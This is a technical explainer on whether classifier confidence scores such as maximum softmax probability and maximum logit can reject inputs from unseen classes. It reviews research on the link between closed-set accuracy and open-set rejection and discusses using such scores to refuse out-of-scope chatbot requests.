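# Can a classifier's confidence on unseen classes be used to refuse out-of-scope requests to language models?

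## How does a classifier decide that an input belongs to none of its classes?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Engineers build one by collecting examples, labelling each with its class, and adjusting the program until its labels match theirs. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes. The intent classifier inside a bank's chatbot has one for each kind of request the bank expects, such as "lost card" or "account balance". A guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels a language model's prompts or responses, may have only two classes, safe and unsafe.

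The classes on the list are the classifier's known classes. In use, the classifier also receives inputs from unseen classes, which had no examples in training. For example, a customer might ask about a service that the bank launched last week, or the digit classifier might receive a letter. An ordinary classifier has no way to answer "none of these". Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that a digit classifier given a letter still outputs one of the ten digits.

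The simplest method is to compute a confidence along with the label and discard the label when the confidence falls below a threshold. The classifier then rejects the input, meaning it decides that the input belongs to none of its known classes. Rejection differs from refusal, which is the whole system's decision not to serve a request, whatever triggered it. A rejection need not end in a refusal, since the chatbot could ask the customer to rephrase. Thresholding works only if inputs from unseen classes tend to get low confidence. Interest in that tendency grew after 2021, when image-recognition researchers reported that it is stronger in more accurate classifiers.

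### The reject option

Rejection by threshold predates modern neural networks. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters despite worn type and electrical noise. Chow weighted the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a correct label has a penalty of 0, a wrong label 1, and a rejection c, where c is between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has probability p, giving its label has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the resulting rule is to reject whenever p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with c = 0.2. The classifier keeps the label whenever its probability is above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

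Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes. If a digit classifier receives a smudge halfway between a 3 and an 8, it splits the probability between those two digits, so its confidence falls below the threshold and it rejects the input. The calculation doesn't account for a letter from another alphabet. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call rejecting the first kind of input ambiguity rejection and rejecting the second novelty rejection. They also describe three designs. A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output. A separated rejector is a stand-alone filter that compares the input with the training data before it reaches the classifier. An integrated rejector is part of the classifier, which learns to output "reject" alongside its ordinary labels. Engineers typically use a separated rejector only for novelty,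 because it has no information about how uncertain the classifier is between classes. A confidence threshold is a dependent rejector, and whether it can also detect novel inputs has to be tested experimentally.

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem of unseen classes. Their argument is geometric. A linear classifier cuts the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, and everything on one side gets the label "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set. A raccoon can land on that side, since nothing limits how far the label extends. They defined open space risk, R_O, as the fraction of the dog-labelled region that lies far from the training examples. Open-set recognition then means finding the function f that minimises

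$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f),$$

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ_r sets the balance between the two.

Scheirer and colleagues noted that earlier work on the reject option dealt with uncertainty about particular samples, which is a different problem from recognizing inputs from unknown classes. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey by Boult and several co-authors, likewise states that "uncertain is not unknown", and adds that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to a learning system. If that is right, no confidence threshold can guarantee that unseen inputs will be rejected, since the result depends on how they happen to score.

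### Two confidence scores

The last layer of a neural classifier outputs one raw number for each known class, its logit. Call the logits z₁ to z_K. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1, which engineers treat as probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Two simple confidence scores follow. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest class probability, and the maximum logit score (MLS) is the highest logit:

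$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k \qquad\qquad \text{MLS}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

With either score s and a threshold t, the classifier rejects x when s(x) < t.

MSP became the standard baseline through Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection", which means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers and tested them on such inputs. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91% and images of typeface characters 92%, which are far too high as estimates of the chance that the label is right. But a randomly chosen real digit still scored higher than a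 randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, and higher than a typeface character about 85% of the time. MSP can therefore rank inputs usefully even when it is a poor estimate of that chance. Treating a score of 0.91 as 91% certainty would let most of the noise through, so an engineer has to choose the threshold by looking at data.

The exponential in softmax explains part of this. Consider a classifier with three classes and two inputs, one with logits (8, 2, 1) and the other with (3, −3, −4). For the first, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁸ gives

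$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6} + e^{-7}} \approx 0.997.$$

The second input gives the same fraction because its logits are the first input's logits minus 5, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no MSP threshold can separate the two. Their maximum logits are 8 and 3, so an MLS threshold of 5 accepts the first and rejects the second.

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether the second input should be rejected, but *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason to think that it often should. The network computes a logit by multiplying a weight vector for the class with a feature vector, the list of numbers by which its earlier layers represent the input. Short feature vectors tend to give a small top logit. When Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the feature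 vectors grew much longer on average for those six classes than for the four unseen ones.

MSP keeps some of this information. Halving every logit in (8, 2, 1) lowers the MSP to 0.93, but doubling them instead raises it only to 0.99999. Near 1, even large differences in the logits barely change the MSP. Bisgin and colleagues found that, for some of their networks, this gave many images an MSP of 1 to any reasonable numerical precision. There were so many that no threshold could make the share of accepted unseen images as low as they wanted to test.

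MLS does not register when an input fits two classes equally well. With logits of (8, 8, 1), the MSP drops to 0.50, while the MLS stays at 8. In the terms of Hendrickx and colleagues, MSP responds well to ambiguity, and MLS keeps more of the signal about novelty. MLS also has no fixed scale, so a threshold of 5 on one network does not transfer to another.

### Measuring how well a score rejects

Raising the confidence threshold rejects more inputs from unseen classes, but also more from known ones. To compare confidence scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random input from a known class gets a higher confidence than a random input from an unseen class. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The 90% and 85% for the digit classifier above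 are AUROC values.

A deployed filter runs at one threshold, and the AUROC can be a misleading guide to its performance there. For example, two scores can both have an AUROC of 90% but perform very differently at the same false positive rate. Score A ranks every unseen input above the lowest tenth of known inputs and below the other nine tenths. Score B ranks four fifths of unseen inputs below every known input and scatters the remaining fifth at random among the known ones, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5. When the threshold flags the lowest 1% of known inputs, score A catches no unseen inputs, while score B catches just over 80% of them. Recall at a 1% false positive rate captures this difference, because it is the share of bad inputs caught when the threshold flags 1% of acceptable ones.

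Neither figure depends on whether the accepted inputs got the right label. The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds that. At each threshold it pairs two quantities: the share of known-class inputs that are accepted *and* correctly labelled, and the share of unseen-class inputs that are accepted. Plotting one against the other gives a curve. (Papers on OSCR call the second quantity the false positive rate. A "false positive" there is an unseen input that got in, whereas for a filter that flags bad requests it is an acceptable request that got flagged. The two usages are close to opposites.)

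Bisgin and colleagues used OSCR to test how reliable AUROC is. In one test, the known classes were all dogs, and the unseen classes came from distant categories such as devices, vehicles and food. They compared MSP and MLS with OpenMax, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each class and adds a score for "unknown". The last three columns give the share of dog images accepted and correctly labelled when the threshold lets in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of images from unseen classes.

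| Score | AUROC | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88% | 8% | 32% | 55% |
| MLS | 97% | 14% | 50% | 66% |
| OpenMax | 92% | 28% | 55% | 62% |

MLS scores clearly higher than OpenMax on AUROC. But OpenMax keeps about twice as many correct labels at the strictest setting, while MLS is ahead in the loosest column. With no rejection, these networks label between 68% and 69% of the dogs correctly, so no figure in those three columns can be higher than that. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use AUROC to judge open-set performance.

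OSCR is only partly suited to a filter that just passes or stops requests. It rewards a classifier for labelling known inputs well, even if its rejections are no better, and such a filter has little use for the fine label. Vaze and colleagues found that, on a subset of small ImageNet photographs, switching from MSP to MLS raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered OSCR from 51.4% to 50.7%. One likely reason is that MSP drops for inputs the network is about to mislabel, and rejecting those inputs does not reduce OSCR. Bisgin and colleagues object that single-number OSCR scores are hard to compare, since papers rarely specify the calculation and the curves of different methods stop at different points. For a filter, recall at a stated false positive rate is more useful, and AUROC is suitable at most for a first screening.

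### New meanings, new styles, and distance

An input can differ from the training data in meaning, because it belongs to an unseen class, or only in style or quality, as with a blurred photograph of a known breed of dog. Vaze and colleagues use the term open-set recognition only for detecting new meanings. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection covers both kinds of difference.

Confidence falls both for inputs from unseen classes and for inputs from known classes in an unfamiliar style, and the score doesn't show which caused the drop. In one experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to tag words in *Wall Street Journal* articles by part of speech, then gave it tweets. Tweets use the same parts of speech, but MSP still distinguished newspaper words from tweeted ones with an AUROC of 80%. On weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose, the figure fell to 61%. A confidence threshold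 on that tagger would reject many tweeted words that belong to classes it knows.

The same confusion can make a method look better in tests than it is. In one common benchmark, researchers train a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks from one collection, then test whether it rejects bees, porcupines and babies from another. Vaze and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from such a test whether the network responds to a new kind of thing or to some low-level difference between the pictures. Their alternative, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, includes datasets in which all classes are variants of one kind, such as species of bird, so that it is clear what counts as a new class.

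Vaze and colleagues also graded unseen classes by their distance from the known ones. ImageNet is a large photograph collection whose categories form a tree ("elephant" sits under "mammal", which sits under "animal"). For each candidate class, they added up the path lengths through the tree to all 1,000 known classes, then labeled classes with large totals "far" and those with small totals "near". For birds, they compared 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. With MLS, the AUROC for birds was 88.3% on the far classes and 79.3% on the near ones. For ImageNet, it was 78.7% on the far classes and 72.8% on the near ones.

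The number of unseen classes mattered far less. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced performance by only about 0.6%. This counts against Scheirer and colleagues' earlier measure of a problem's "openness", which used only the numbers of classes. How hard an unseen class is to reject depends mostly on how closely it resembles a known one.

MLS also has less of an advantage over MSP when the unseen classes resemble the known ones. When Bisgin and colleagues drew both from the same categories, MLS had an AUROC of 84% and MSP 80%. But at the threshold that accepted 10% of images from unseen classes, MSP accepted and correctly labelled 54% of images from known classes, and MLS 52%.

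### Four questions about one request

With a chatbot or a language model, four questions about a request are also easy to confuse: which class it belongs to, whether it resembles the training data, whether it is harmful, and whether it is within scope, that is, among the tasks and subjects the system is meant to serve. For example, a bank's assistant might use an intent classifier trained on English requests about cards, payments, balances and transfers. Each of the following invented requests causes trouble on exactly one of the four questions.

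| Request | Which class? | Like the training data? | Harmful? | Within scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My card is gone and someone has paid with it." | **Lost card or disputed payment** | Yes | No | Yes |
| A plain lost-card report, written in Welsh | Lost card | **No** | No | Yes |
| "Move my mum's savings to my account. I have her password and she won't notice." | Transfer | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
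| "What's my balance at the bank across the road?" | Balance | Yes | No | **No** |

The intent classifier's MSP would probably be low for the first two requests and high for the last two. A threshold on it would then turn away both customers with a lost card, whom the bank wants to help, and let through the theft request and the question about another bank's account, which the bank wants to refuse.

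These requests are deliberately hard cases. A request to the same assistant for a soup recipe is easier because it fits no class, resembles nothing in the training data and lies outside the bank's business. The answers agree, so a confidence threshold has a fair chance of working. The Welsh request is benign novelty, meaning input that is unlike the training data but acceptable, and a filter that rejects novel input will keep refusing such requests. Catching the theft request requires a classifier trained to recognize harm. An unseen class can also be well within scope. If the bank starts to sell travel insurance, the first question about it belongs to a class with no training examples, but the bank wants the assistant to accept it.

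## Are more accurate classifiers better at rejecting unseen classes?

Vaze and colleagues reported in 2021 that classifiers get better at rejecting unseen classes as their closed-set accuracy rises. Closed-set accuracy is the share of correct labels on test inputs that all belong to known classes. If the finding holds in general, engineers could improve rejection simply by training more accurate classifiers.

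Many people would have expected more accurate classifiers to be worse at rejecting unseen classes, because features fitted very tightly to the known classes might be useless for anything else. Researchers had also mostly treated labelling and rejection as separate problems. Papers on new rejection methods often left out closed-set accuracy, so readers couldn't tell whether a method rejected better because of its design or because its classifier was better trained.

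### Small benchmarks

Researchers usually simulate unseen classes by leaving some classes of a labelled dataset out of training. Vaze and colleagues used the splits that were standard in the field. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, and they trained the classifier on six and treated the other four as unseen. In two further tests, they trained it on four CIFAR-10 classes and used 10 or 50 classes from a related dataset, CIFAR-100, as the unseen ones. The hardest test used TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones. They repeated each test with five different choices of known classes.

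The same small network was trained in three ways. The plain version used ordinary training and measured confidence with MSP. ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning) learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside the class. An input far from that point gets a high confidence. ARPL+CS adds artificial "confusing samples" during training as stand-ins for unseen classes.

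Across datasets and methods, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line. However, the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unseen digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how hard the images are, and that part is little evidence about whether improving a classifier on one fixed task would improve its rejection of unseen classes.

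### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment avoids that problem by keeping the task fixed. Vaze and colleagues tested ready-made networks of several designs, all trained to label the same 1,000 classes, on near and far unseen classes, which they call "hard" and "easy". The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the near classes and 0.63 on the far ones. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit on accuracy accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC on the near classes and 40% on the far ones. Accuracy is therefore some help in choosing between two unrelated networks, but less so when the unseen classes are far.

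Within a single family of networks, the correlation was almost perfect. For five ResNets (a widely used design) with 18 to 152 layers, it was 0.99 on the near classes and 1.00 on the far ones. For four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it was 0.97. But these are very few networks, and because networks in one family differ mainly in depth, the correlation could be due to something other than accuracy that also changes with depth.

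One network, a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, departed from the trend on both sets of unseen classes. Vaze and colleagues point out that it had an advantage because it had trained on a larger part of ImageNet, including the supposedly unseen classes, before its final training on the 1,000 known ones. This makes it hard to count the ViT as evidence for or against the claim.

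### Raising accuracy one step at a time

A correlation across existing networks doesn't show that raising a network's accuracy will make it better at rejecting unseen classes. Vaze and colleagues tested this more directly on TinyImageNet by improving the training of one small network in stages. In the table, a "pass" means one run through the training images, and every row after the first uses MLS.

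| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, scored with MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Same network, scored with MLS | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Patches cut out of the training images | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| Varied random distortions instead of cut patches | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes, with restarts of the schedule | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual warm-up of the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.4% |
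| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.93. Vaze and colleagues chose the distortion and label-smoothing settings using only accuracy on held-out images from known classes. Rejection still improved, which is good evidence that ordinary improvements in training can help.

But AUROC did not rise in proportion to accuracy. Doubling the number of passes and changing the schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2, while label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6. Label smoothing accounted for about a third of the AUROC gain between the second and eighth rows, but less than a tenth of the accuracy gain.

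In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing sets the correct class's target somewhat below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes, so it acts directly on the confidence scores as well as on the labels. On all the other small benchmarks, the best amount of smoothing was none. The experiment is stronger evidence that better training improves rejection than that higher accuracy does, a distinction that became important when researchers compared 56 training recipes in 2026.

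### Matching the specialised methods

If ordinary training matters this much, specialised rejection methods should lose most of their advantage over a plain classifier that is equally well trained. Vaze and colleagues retrained both and compared their AUROC.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier with MSP, as earlier papers reported it | 97.8% | 88.6% | 67.7% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
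| ARPL+CS, as first published | 99.7% | 96.7% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 78.2% |
| ARPL+CS, retrained | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 82.5% |
| Plain classifier with MLS, retrained | 99.3% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 83.0% |

The plain classifier gained 15.6 points on average over its earlier figures and came within 0.03 points of the retrained ARPL+CS. It also beat the best previously published result on four of the six benchmarks. Earlier papers had compared their methods with an undertrained classifier, which explains part of the gain. The 57.7% on TinyImageNet came from a network trained for only 30 passes over the training data, while Vaze and colleagues got 68.9% with the simplest of their own training setups.

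OpenHybrid and OSRCI were exceptions. OpenHybrid, which estimates how common an input's features are in the training data, kept its lead on CIFAR-10 with a published score of 95.0%, though Vaze and colleagues couldn't reproduce its reported performance with their shorter training. OSRCI, which trains on artificial images as an extra "unknown" class, reached only 62.6% on TinyImageNet even after retraining, and its score on SVHN fell by about a point.

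Vaze and colleagues concluded that they had insufficient evidence to reject the idea, posed as a question in their paper's subtitle, that a good closed-set classifier is all you need. This is much weaker than confirming the idea.

### How well do accurate classifiers reject?

A classifier can be better than other classifiers at rejecting unseen classes and still be poor at it. On the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy had AUROCs of 78.7% for far classes and 72.8% for near ones. A random photograph from a near unseen class therefore got a higher confidence than a random photograph from a known class more than a quarter of the time. ARPL had slightly higher AUROCs, 79.3% and 74.0%, although its accuracy was slightly lower at 78.2%.

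The benchmark also has collections of birds, cars and aircraft, where the near unseen classes can closely resemble known ones. A near unseen car may share its make, model and body type with a known one and differ only in year. Among the aircraft, the nearest unseen classes are variants from families, such as the Airbus A330, that also include known variants.

Networks for such tasks are usually pretrained on ImageNet, but some ImageNet classes overlap with these collections. To keep the test fair, Vaze and colleagues instead started from a network trained without labels on pictures of places. With MLS, the aircraft classifier had an AUROC of 90.7% on the far classes and 82.3% on the near ones.

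The car results show most clearly that high accuracy does not guarantee good rejection of unseen classes. The classifier labelled 97.1% of known cars correctly, but its OSCR on the near classes was 81.1%. OSCR, measured as the area under the OSCR curve, would equal the accuracy if every unseen car scored below every known one. The 16-point gap comes from pairs in which an unseen car scored higher than a correctly labelled known car. Accuracy on the known cars had almost no room to improve, so closing the gap would require something other than higher accuracy.

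### A check on 525 classifiers

In a much larger comparison, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 publicly available classifiers, all built for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes (*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*).

Galil and colleagues mainly worried that any fixed set of unseen classes might be unfair. An earlier test, ImageNet-O, used images chosen because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, so every other network in the study did better on it than the ResNet-50. They instead built a separate test for each classifier. They started with the full ImageNet and removed the known classes, along with any class that contained a known one or fell within it. They also removed objects that tend to appear in the same photographs, such as pool tables and pool balls. For each remaining class, they computed the classifier's average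 MSP on 150 images and sorted the classes by it. They then picked 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from level 0, where the classifier was least confident, to level 10, where it was most confident, and measured AUROC on 50 fresh images per class.

Accuracy had the strongest correlation with AUROC of all the factors examined. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the networks on the two measures, was 0.65 overall and between 0.6 and 0.73 on levels 0 to 8. Accuracy was much less informative on level 10, the hardest, where AUROC fell to near chance. The level 10 results are partly a product of the design, since that level collects the classes that best fool each classifier, but they do show that such classes exist for accurate networks too.

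Larger networks tended to reject unseen classes better in some architecture families and worse in others. Among ResNets, the rank correlation between parameter count and AUROC was 0.79, but it was −0.94 in the Twins family and −0.85 in Res2Net.

Vaze and colleagues noticed that their trend looked less clear at very high accuracy. They suggested that AUROC might have been too close to 100% for a pattern to show, or that the relationship might weaken. The first explanation seems insufficient, because the rank correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of Galil and colleagues' classifiers, even though ImageNet leaves plenty of room for AUROC to improve. Some drop is expected when comparing only networks with similar accuracy, but that is the relevant comparison for someone choosing among today's best networks.

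Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), two of whom were on the 2021 team, found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that OOD detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but was inversely correlated with it on large ones. OOD detection includes changes of style as well as new classes, so this doesn't directly contradict the ImageNet results, but it makes it risky to assume that the 0.95 correlation will hold in a new setting.

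Prior exposure is also a problem in the larger study. Galil and colleagues found that pretraining on the full ImageNet improved rejection, and that a group of ViTs did better than all other networks. But their unseen classes also came from the full ImageNet, so a network pretrained on it may already have trained on many of them. This problem doesn't affect their finding that knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved rejection in comparisons between otherwise identical training setups. Like label smoothing, distillation replaces all-or-nothing targets with graded ones.

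### The calibration argument

Why should a classifier that is better at telling dogs from cats also be better at rejecting raccoons? Vaze and colleagues offer one explanation based on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all inputs that get an MSP of 0.7, for example, it should label 70% correctly. In symbols, if ŷ is the label the classifier gives and y the true one,

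$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{MSP} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

The argument starts with cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimise. It penalises a low probability on the correct class, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. With unlimited training data, a classifier that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore be perfectly calibrated. Real classifiers have limited data, so Vaze and colleagues assume that a classifier with fewer test errors is closer to this ideal. More accurate classifiers should then be better calibrated, and their low confidence should be a better sign that the label is wrong. Any label the classifier gives an input from an unseen class is wrong, so low confidence should also be a better sign of an unseen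 class.

The last step doesn't follow, because the definition of calibration and the training loss cover only inputs from known classes. Two digit classifiers could give identical probabilities for every image of a digit and both be perfectly calibrated, yet have confidences of 0.99 and 0.3 when given a letter. The definition allows both, so the calibration argument gives no reason to expect the lower confidence. Some researchers go further and argue that a classifier trained only on known classes lacks the information needed to recognise a new one.

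A smaller gap is that calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on that score can separate one input from another.

Galil and colleagues used a measure more relevant to the calibration argument, namely how often a classifier was more confident in a known-class image it labelled correctly than in one it labelled incorrectly. Classifiers that did well on this also tended to do well on unseen classes, with rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.5. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlations rose to between 0.54 and 0.77, and the measure became a better predictor of performance on unseen classes than accuracy. So spotting one's own errors and rejecting new classes do seem to be connected, at least for photographs. This is an empirical finding, though, and the calibration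 argument doesn't explain it.

### Why known inputs get long feature vectors

The second explanation is about the length of the feature vector. Write φ for that vector and w₁ to w_K for the weight vectors of the known classes. For an input whose correct class is c, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\,w_c \cdot \phi + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j \cdot \phi}.$$

Each product is a logit, so doubling the length of φ doubles every logit. In a network with three classes, an input with logits (2, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.24 if the first class is correct, and doubling φ reduces the loss to 0.04. Training therefore keeps pushing such inputs further from the origin, where all features are zero.

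If the second class is correct instead, the network is wrong and the loss is 2.24. Doubling the vector now raises the loss to 4.04, while shrinking it to zero lowers the loss to 1.10. Turning the vector towards the right class works best, but when the network can't do that, a short vector limits the loss. The vectors for hard or ambiguous inputs should therefore stay near the origin.

This fits the difference in length that Vaze and colleagues found when they trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from known and unseen classes started out with vectors of similar length, and the lengths diverged only as training went on. One version of the network had two-dimensional features, which let the researchers plot them. With six classes in two dimensions, a vector has little room to avoid matching a wrong class except by getting shorter. In the usual version, with 128 dimensions, a vector could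 also point away from all the wrong classes, but the same difference in length appeared.

The paper concludes that a stronger classifier produces longer feature vectors for inputs it is confident about, while the vectors for uncertain inputs stay short. If images from unseen classes behave like uncertain inputs, their vectors will be short too, which is why the paper prefers the maximum logit score (MLS). Vector length worked remarkably well as a confidence score even without the logits.

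Wang and colleagues later found that known inputs had longer vectors on both CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs. Among the scores they compared on small benchmarks, MLS and a related score that combines all the logits tended to do best. MLS had a modest advantage over MSP, averaging 90.3% AUROC compared with 88.9% for ordinarily trained networks on four open-set benchmarks.

When Galil and colleagues replaced MSP with MLS, rejection got worse for most of their 525 networks. Some improved a great deal, including the best network in the study, a large ViT, which gained 10.6%. If longer vectors reliably indicated a known class in every network, MSP, which discards the length, would rarely beat MLS. The vector-length explanation probably holds for certain networks and training methods, and an engineer would have to check whether it applies to the network they are using.

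It also has the same gap as the calibration argument, because the loss explains why hard *training* inputs end up near the origin but not why images from unseen classes would.

### Missing familiar features

According to the familiarity hypothesis, confidence falls on unseen classes mainly because familiar features are missing, so the network doesn't have to detect anything new. Each number in a feature vector is roughly the output of a detector for some pattern, perhaps fur, a wheel or a beak. The logit for "dog" is a weighted sum of these outputs, with positive weights on patterns typical of dogs. A photograph of an unfamiliar object activates few of the detectors that matter for any known class, so all the logits stay small.

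This would explain why accuracy and rejection often improve together. To separate dogs from wolves, a network needs detectors that respond to dogs and little else. Such detectors raise accuracy and are also less likely to respond to an unseen class, such as raccoons.

The hypothesis also predicts some mistakes. If a sofa hides half of a dog, many familiar features are missing, so the classifier may reject the photograph even though "dog" is a known class. If a dog stands beside a kind of machine that wasn't in the training data, the dog provides all the familiar features and the classifier fails to detect the machine. An unseen class that has every feature of a known class, plus something extra, should score about as high as the known class.

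One of Galil and colleagues' hardest cases may well be an example of this last mistake. The monarch butterfly is a known ImageNet class, but the viceroy, which looks almost the same, is not. The viceroy has a black line across its hindwing that the monarch lacks. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs, and the viceroy was among the classes at the hardest level for most or even all of them. A classifier could label every monarch correctly without using that line, because none of its training images required it to tell a monarch from a viceroy. It could therefore become more accurate on the known classes without learning the difference.

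Two later papers try to use information that familiar features don't capture. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors that rely only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made of new ones. Its method looks for parts of the input that the network's features don't explain, and the paper reports fewer misses as a result.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose that training gives small weights to features that don't help separate the known classes, and that these weights suppress information that could have revealed an unseen one. Their score combines the features before and after the weights are applied, and both parts were necessary for its performance. They report significantly better rejection than earlier methods across several network designs. If their explanation is right, some accurate classifiers already compute useful evidence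 that an input belongs to an unseen class but discard it before the confidence score is calculated, so a different score could help where more accuracy would not.

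## When does higher accuracy stop helping?

Higher accuracy stops being a reliable sign of better rejection when it comes from certain modern training methods. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 image classifiers, all 50-layer ResNets that label the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each was trained with a different combination of image distortions, loss function, schedule and other settings. AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached that of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly.

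### Fifty-six networks of one design

In earlier comparisons, a more accurate network often also had a different design or more layers, either of which could change its confidence on unseen classes. Krumpl and colleagues kept the design and training data fixed, so differences between their networks come from the training recipe or from chance variation between training runs. They also left out networks trained on anything beyond the 1,000 classes, so none had the prior exposure to unseen classes that makes the vision transformer's results in the 2021 study hard to interpret.

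Fifteen of the networks used adversarial training, which adds small perturbations chosen to fool the network to the training images. Another 22 used augmentation, which distorts, restyles or blends the images. Seven learned their features mainly by comparing images with one another, and ten used recent training recipes that combine many changes to raise accuracy. The last two were the standard network and one whose random filters stayed fixed during training.

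The researchers applied 21 detection methods to each network, including MSP and MLS. These methods compute a confidence score from a finished network without retraining it. The eight test sets contained only images from outside the known classes, in four groups:

- near sets, including the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark
- far sets, such as photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist
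- extreme sets, such as handwritten digits
- synthetic images that imitate problems such as a failed sensor

### A rise and a weak fall

The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.19%, −0.082 above that level, and 0.04 over the whole range. Above 76.19%, AUROC therefore has only a weak tendency to fall, on average, as accuracy rises. For any one detector and test set, knowing that a network is more accurate than the standard one barely helps predict how well it rejects unseen classes.

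These correlations probably pool thousands of results, one for each combination of network, detector and test set. Krumpl and colleagues report even the correlation of 0.04 as highly significant, and one that small could not be significant if calculated from only 56 averages. Pooling adds large differences between detectors and between test sets, which hide much of any trend across networks. Ranking the 26 networks above 76.19% by their average AUROC instead gives a correlation with accuracy of about −0.5.

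Even that fall is mostly a difference between groups of recipes. Fifteen of the 26 used augmentation. Two of these are the plain MixUp and CutMix networks, whose techniques are described below, and the other 13 had average AUROCs between 86% and 90%. The MixUp and CutMix networks and the remaining 11 ranged from 74% to 87%. A few of the 56 networks show how loosely accuracy and rejection are linked:

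| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Restyled images only | 60.2% | 84.7% |
| Adversarial training at zero strength | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| "A1", a combined modern recipe | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| "TorchVision 2", another combined recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The network trained on restyled images, to make it rely on shape rather than texture, was 20 points less accurate than A1 but had the same average AUROC. The networks trained with MixUp and AugMix had almost the same accuracy, but their AUROC differed by more than five points.

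The rise at lower accuracies comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training reduces accuracy and shrinks the gaps between logits, and at zero strength it is the same as ordinary training. Much of the rise therefore shows the effect of reducing the strength of adversarial training. It is weaker evidence that making an ordinary, mediocre classifier more accurate would improve rejection.

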